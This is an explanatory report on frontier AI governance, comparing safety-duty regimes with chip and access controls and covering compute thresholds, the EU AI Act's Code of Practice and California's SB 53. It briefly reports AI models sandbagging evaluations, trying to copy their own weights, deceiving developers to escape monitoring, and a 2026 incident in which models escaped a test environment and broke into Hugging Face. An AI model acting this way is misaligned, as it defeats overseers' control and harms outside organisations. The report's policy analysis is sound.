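# Process-Oriented and Access-Oriented Approaches to Governing Frontier AI

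## The two approaches and the ideas behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can afford to build one. These models can write, program and analyse across almost any subject, which worries governments because a model that can help a chemist could also help a poisoner. The developer also may not know everything a model can do when it goes on sale. Since 2023, legislators and officials have proposed, passed and sometimes revoked many measures against these dangers. Most draw on one or both of two ideas.

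A process-oriented approach sets duties, on behalf of society as a whole, for how developers build, test, secure, release and report on frontier models. A developer might have to check a new model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents to a regulator and publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers the developer tests for, the thresholds it sets and the safeguards each threshold triggers. Once the developer has met its duties, almost anyone may use the model.

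An access-oriented approach treats the model as a national-security asset. It limits who may obtain advanced chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and who may use the finished product. The restrictions depend more on the buyer than on the builder, so a company may be allowed to sell a chip to a customer in Texas but not to one in Shanghai.

Company safety frameworks and the early legal thresholds belong almost entirely to the process-oriented side. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a preprint on graded access to powerful models, criticizes this focus, arguing that the thresholds place stricter requirements on developers as capability rises but barely address who gets the capability afterwards. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to sort users into access tiers.

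Four questions bring out the differences.

| | Process-oriented approach | Access-oriented approach |
|---|---|---|
| What does the state regulate? | The developer's conduct: tests, security, release decisions, reports | The transfer of chips or weights, and the use of a model |
| What triggers the rule? | A property of the model or the company, such as training compute, measured capability or revenue | Who or where the recipient is, together with the power of the chip or model |
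| Who decides? | Usually a legislature and a regulator, often with outside auditors | Usually the executive, through trade and security officials |
| Which harm do the rule-makers fear? | Accidents, loss of control, and misuse by anyone | Misuse by foreign adversaries and criminals, and the loss of a strategic lead |

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the London defence think tank, compares two ways a government can examine a frontier model. The EU's AI Office may demand documents and run evaluations under published law. A US executive order from the same month provides for a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that a narrow circle then decides who may use the models, using criteria outsiders cannot examine.

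Both labels are ideal types, or simplified patterns for comparing real regimes, most of which mix the two approaches. For example, a duty to protect model weights from theft regulates the developer's process, but its purpose is to keep other people from obtaining the model.

The term "process-oriented" has another meaning in this field. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished "nomocratic" orders, which supply procedures for solving problems without fixing a goal, from "teleocratic" orders, which pursue a set goal. Ball gives a constitution as an example of a nomocratic order. His plan would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.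 This plan is process-oriented in both senses. A law that requires developers to test whether their models help with nuclear weapons imposes duties on a process, but it is not process-oriented in Hayek's sense because it has a definite goal.

### From chips to hosted use

Developing a frontier model starts with specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which developers buy by the tens of thousands or rent from cloud companies. Access rules can apply at this stage, because a government can forbid a chip sale before any model exists, whatever the buyer meant to train. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes export controls on GPUs from "model-level governance", meaning measures that depend on what a particular model can do. Duties on developers have little to apply to this early, though a state can make chip sellers and cloud companies report their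 large customers.

During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the weights. Process-oriented duties become substantial at this stage. A law can require notice before the run starts, a risk assessment, tests partway through and protection against theft. Access rules affect training mainly by controlling who can get the chips.

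Training a model produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, so anyone can download, modify and run it, and no one can recall it. Ball points out that people who have the weights can also remove the built-in safeguards, often with very little compute. Both approaches therefore regulate the weights. Process-oriented rules require the developer to test the model before publishing its weights and to secure any weights it keeps, while access-oriented rules bar certain people from having the weights at all.

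A developer that keeps its weights private sells hosted access to its model. The model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can refuse a request, check who the customer is and close an account. At this stage, process-oriented duties cover monitoring and incident reports, while access-oriented limits restrict who can be a customer.

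A licence can serve either approach. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a state could require prior approval: training, the release of weights, and access through an API. It draws on the way US agencies approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A licence is process-oriented if the developer obtains it by showing that the model is safe, and access-oriented if the developer obtains it by promising to serve only vetted customers.

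### Training compute as a trigger

Legislators need some way to pick out frontier models before anyone knows what the models can do. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain how to estimate it with a short rule:

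training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments of the training text. For each token, the model first computes a prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

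Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is well above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and could pose systemic risk. But it is only about a third of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting to the US government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded. The model's developer would therefore have had heavy duties under the EU threshold but none under the US one.

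The numbers are close to those of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the short rule and 4.06 × 10^25 using a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. A second, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the developer achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, partly because developers can report these figures without disclosing the model's design.

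The short rule counts only active parameters, which matters for regulation because many models use only a small part of the network for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that used 40 billion per token would come out at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

Compute has advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders such as cloud companies can help to check it, and it rises with cost, so the duties fall on the richest firms. But it is only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming less reliable. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year, which is why Erben and colleagues would use thresholds only to single out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any given time. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, add that much of the progress now comes after training, when users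 spend more compute on each answer or build software around the model. They cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that performed on par with OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts, though no training threshold would have caught it. Ball concludes that the law should regulate the firm and all its models, since "the model" is too unstable a unit.

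### Three early proposals

Between July 2023 and April 2024 three groups in the United States published plans that still mark out much of the ground.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out a full version of the process-oriented approach. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They base their argument on three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, because particular skills sometimes improve suddenly as models grow and nobody can test for every task. Second, safeguards on a released model may not stop determined users. Third, capabilities proliferate. Creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta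 gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

The paper proposes three building blocks. The first is a set of safety standards written by experts from industry, universities and civil society. The second is visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is compliance, through voluntary certification at first, an authority that can impose fines, and, for the riskiest models only, a licence to deploy and perhaps to develop. The argument for licensing development is that a model can be stolen, and may be widely used inside the company, before its release. US law offers a precedent, since it requires most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government and submit to inspections.

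The standards would require risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, monitoring after release, and deployment decisions based on the assessed risk. For a model with some severe risks and some safe uses, that could mean identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose). A developer that cannot reduce a model's severe risks would have to withhold it and possibly delete it. So even this plan restricts access when the risks are severe. The paper acknowledges three drawbacks: early rules may become fixed while the science is still immature, companies may capture a regulator that knows less than they do, and the cost of compliance may protect incumbents.

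Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had much less patience with the industry. Their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) starts from near-term harms: scams, election manipulation, discrimination and the loss of privacy and autonomy. In the medium and longer term, the groups also fear severe environmental damage, large-scale disruption of work and a further concentration of power in the biggest technology companies. They want agencies to enforce existing civil-rights, consumer and competition law immediately. They would ban practices such as predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing, and bar the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI businesses. The framework does not address foreign adversaries or use a compute threshold.

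Its third principle puts the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show at every stage that their systems are not harmful. The principle is based on drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. The groups say the comparison is not exact, and it is weakest for frontier models, because a drug can be tested against its intended use, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will do. The groups and Anderljung and colleagues disagree about the industry's role. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to pilot the practices that later become standards. The advocacy groups think that any regime that relies on the industry's cooperation, or mainly on audits, will end up strengthening the industry.

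National security became prominent in April 2024, when Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a short framework for Congress to discuss. According to the announcement by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the framework aims to put the national-security implications of AI first and to keep the American industry ahead of foreign adversaries. The framework, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), names biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It covers only models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those four fields.

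The senators' plan covers each stage from the sale of chips to the release of a model. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign persons. Developers would notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards against the four dangers and secure their models against leaks and theft. They would also need a licence before release, and its tier would determine how widely they could release the model. A low-risk model might be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The senators offered four options for the oversight body: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investment. The plan combines the notices and evaluations of the process-oriented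 approach with the customer screening and release tiers of the access-oriented one.

MIRI, a research institute that warns of AI beyond human control, praised the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but asked the senators to widen the framework's short list of dangers beyond misuse. It argued that an autonomous system its makers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people, a danger that vetting customers does not address.

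### What the proposals take for granted

Plans like these work only if certain assumptions hold. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) offer a method for finding those assumptions. They break each proposal into four parts, then look at how the parts depend on one another: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They consider "who" and "how" together to ask whether the people named can do the job. A plan that relies on outside auditors, for instance, assumes that enough competent auditors exist and that companies will let them in. They consider "how" alongside "why" and "what" to ask whether the tool would achieve the aim.

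The CSET team applied the method to the three plans above, to OpenAI's 2023 account of how it handles frontier risk, and to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

All five proposals assume that developers need safety and risk-management frameworks or standards, that developers, users and governments must share information, and that company disclosures about AI development are useful. Four of the five assume that government has the technical talent for tasks such as setting standards, and four assume that a working profession of third-party auditors exists. Narayanan and colleagues doubt both, pointing to a shortage of technical staff in the United States and to auditors who lack independence.

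The proposals agree less about access. OpenAI's document, SB 1047 and the Senate framework assume that developers can prevent a model from being leaked or stolen. The two government proposals also assume that compute providers should screen their customers. The senators favour licences, as do Anderljung and colleagues, but SB 1047 does not include them. Only SB 1047 assumes a kill switch, meaning that a developer can shut a model down completely and a compute provider can cut off a customer.

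The proposals in this sample share process-oriented duties but differ on access limits. The sample is small and entirely American, and four of the five author groups were not writing mainly about national security. The coding is also debatable. Narayanan and colleagues treat silence on a point as the absence of an assumption, and they record that the academic proposal does not address leaks and theft. But Anderljung and colleagues discuss theft at some length and suggest that a development licence could require security measures against it.

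In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty on developers to make frontier systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. Regulators would closely supervise how developers follow the principles. The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that risks change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives at odds with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They concede that a reader who rejects these assumptions may have good reason to prefer detailed rules from the start.

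Access limits work only if a capability stays scarce long enough for the restriction to matter. Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold within roughly a year, which would make it available to many more people. Goemans and colleagues also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm no matter who has the capability.

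## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models is the most comprehensive process-oriented regime now in operation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its published answers on the Act that the chapter covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

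The AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

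Article 55 places additional duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

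Article 55 is about a page long and doesn't specify how much testing or security is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, provides the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), expands the four duties into ten commitments over 40 pages. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs, and the chapter has much in common with that 2023 proposal, though it contains no licensing requirement.

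### One developer's path through the rules

Suppose a developer plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The training run will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 a little over a quarter of the way through, and the model will then fall into the systemic-risk class.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers can know this in advance because they plan large training runs and allocate the compute beforehand, according to Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general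 purpose AI models*, 2025). If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as presenting systemic risk.

A developer that has signed the Code must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of submitting the notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. For each main danger, the framework must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and outline the safeguards that each tier requires. A developer might set one biological tier at a model that gives a novice real help with a known pathogen, and a higher one at a model that helps experts design a new pathogen. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

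During training, the developer runs quick, often automated tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a set amount of compute. It then carries out a full assessment before release. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for other systemic risks that its model might create.

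Many of the testing rules are meant to keep developers from underestimating what a model can do. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must give it the tools it would have in real use. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Where appropriate, they should have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

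Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer makes that decision. It compares the results with its own risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary withhold or restrict the release. The AI Office does not approve the model beforehand, but the developer must normally give it a Model Report by the day of release. The report must justify the decision, describe the conditions in which the justification would fail, and give the relevant test results. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples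 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples.

Developers must protect the weights throughout, with security that can at least stop insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders, because a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company. Developers must encrypt the weights, register every device that stores them, screen staff who can reach them, and run models inside isolated environments. They have to plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service only if they expect one, whereas hostile states are usually the main concern of access-oriented measures.

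After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
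| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for first reporting an incident starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer must then provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. For its most capable models, it must update the Model Report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. It must also review the framework every year and keep the main technical documents for ten years.

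### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, having called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

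A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the Act, but must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. According to the Commission, signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Signatories can still be found in breach of the Act, because under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a formal European standard would give companies a legal presumption that they comply.

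### Powers, fines and the first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The delay gave developers a year to work with the AI Office. Developers have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

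The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for giving misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can review any of these decisions (Recital 169).

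In 2026, after companies and others reported difficulties in applying the Act, the EU amended it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) describes the main delay, which gives most "high-risk" systems, a separate category defined by use, until December 2027 to comply. The amendments did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models or the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

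The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

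The Commission took a harder tone in September, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that it could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. By November it had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

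### Protection for society as a whole

The EU regime covers harms that can occur without a foreign adversary. Under the Code, developers looking for systemic risks must consider major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. They need not find a systemic risk in every area, and the four risks that all signatories must assess are much closer to the usual list of catastrophes. Even so, two of those four, loss of control and manipulation, could come from a model used by an ordinary, law-abiding customer.

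The Act also involves a wide range of people. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that deserves designation. Member states sit on an AI Board, and an Advisory Forum brings in outside groups. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a civil-liberties organisation and one from a Portuguese analytics company. Members of the public can complain to the AI Office, whistleblowers have a confidential channel, and companies that build on a model can report its developer. The forum only advises and the Commission decides, but security officials do not control the process.

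Other EU laws deal with the finished product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface proposes using that law to address risks from the service's design and use, such as harm to children or elections. She argues that the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models.

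Open-weight models face fewer obligations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on their models, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

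Under the Code, a developer may publish the weights of a systemic-risk model only if it first finds the risks acceptable. The developer's safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and it must take the method of release into account. This standard is hard to meet for published weights, because anyone can modify them and they cannot be recalled. The Code therefore suggests that a developer might withhold the weights at first or limit early use to vetted customers. These access limits arise from the developer's own risk assessment and do not depend on a customer's nationality.

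The security rules stop applying once the developer publishes the model's weights. They never apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download, because stealing it would give a thief little that was new.

### Compute as a legal trigger

Erben et al. and Goemans et al. have shown why training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A legal trigger based on compute can include models that are less capable than their compute suggests and miss models that are more capable.

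The 10^25 FLOP threshold can cover too many models. When the European Commission explained it in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Better algorithms and cheaper chips have since moved the frontier far beyond 10^25 FLOP. A new model with the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model in 2024, would still be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it were well behind the best models.

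The developer of such a model can contest the presumption. Under the Code, it can also skip the independent evaluation for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts the details of a law without reopening the whole text. Under Recital 111, the threshold should be adjusted as technology improves, and benchmarks should supplement the FLOP count.

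Missing a dangerous model is the more worrying error. The model in the earlier example, which uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, would fall outside the presumption however capable it was. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its measured capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can use. But officials first have to learn that the model exists and what it can do, and by then it may be on sale.

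Erben and colleagues would use compute only to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and the EU regime mostly works that way. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its evaluations determine which safeguards it needs, and extra FLOP add no legal duties. The Code also goes some way towards Ball's proposal to regulate the firm instead of the individual model, since a safety framework covers a developer's whole range of models and assigns responsibility for risk up to board level. The regime's weakness is that every correction for a bad threshold depends on the Commission noticing the problem and acting.

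### Cost, vagueness and weak enforcement

The Code requires weeks of testing, outside evaluators, strong security and reports that developers must keep revising. This burden falls on few companies, and those that spend enough to train a frontier model can usually pay to test it. Critics of such rules fear that only the largest companies can afford them, but small and medium-sized firms may submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

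Some of this work was also established practice before the Code appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches measures in the Code's third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents that describe similar commitments. This weakens the claim that the Code created a new bureaucracy, although a published policy does not prove that a company follows it or that following it is inexpensive. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since built a safety framework template from the Code's requirements, which should save newcomers some drafting.

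The Code's vagueness is a more serious problem. CSET, the Georgetown centre, regards the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is precise about procedure but vague on the central question of how much risk is too much. Developers write their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so two companies could set different limits and both claim to comply. Many duties also depend on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

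Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision, so they would defend much of this. Under the EU regime, that supervision requires the AI Office to be able to tell a careful risk assessment from one written to suit the developer.

It is doubtful that the EU can enforce the Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. Uuk reports that in September The New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit and found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter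 that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The Commission replies that the Act is now "fully enforced" and that it has the power to act. It does have that power, and a few months is a short time to judge a regulator. But a threat to recall a model is credible only if the AI Office can establish that something is wrong, and its record on this so far is poor. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that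 the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

The breach also exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to manage risks and track serious incidents over the model's whole life. A company could argue that an unreleased model is outside the Act, and the AI Office could answer that the duties begin well before release. The European Commission can state its view in guidelines, but these are not binding, and its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

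## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have adopted a lighter process-oriented design than the EU's. Each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. California passed the first such law in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging "de facto national standard", although Congress could still override them.

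### SB 1047 and the California report

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release, according to The Hill. Michigan Public (2024) adds that it would have made companies legally liable for harms their models caused and required the "kill switch" described earlier. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could therefore have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had followed its own plan.

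When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models, which conflicts with that objection. His other concern, that strict rules would burden California's companies in a global race, better explains the change in design.

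After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They started from the premise that developers know far more than anyone else about how they test and secure their models. As a warning, they cited tobacco companies, which had concealed what their own research showed about smoking. The experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would keep the lead on safety practice but would have to disclose enough for others to check them. The tools would be public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation.

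SB 53, also by Wiener, was written to carry out these recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The bill adopts disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but it doesn't require outside evaluation; developers only have to describe how they use third parties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

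### SB 53 clause by clause

**Coverage.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and come under the law. Compute used to answer users does not count, which leaves open one of the gaps Goemans and colleagues identified.

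Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no civil penalty under it for ignoring these duties.

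**The risks.** SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
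- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination, privacy and public mental health, which signatories of the EU Code must at least consider, are outside this definition.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten, so a developer could arguably satisfy the item on third-party assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes these frameworks enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework now violates the law. A developer may change its framework, but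 it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

**Reports before deployment.** A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the system card, which companies already tend to publish with a new model. Government officials do not review the report before release.

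A company can use a model internally for months before it must publish a report. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This wording seems to require no summary from a developer that has made no assessment, although the developer's framework must explain how it assesses this risk.

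**Incident reports.** Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU Code requires a report within five days of the theft itself. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an omission Wiener considers a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

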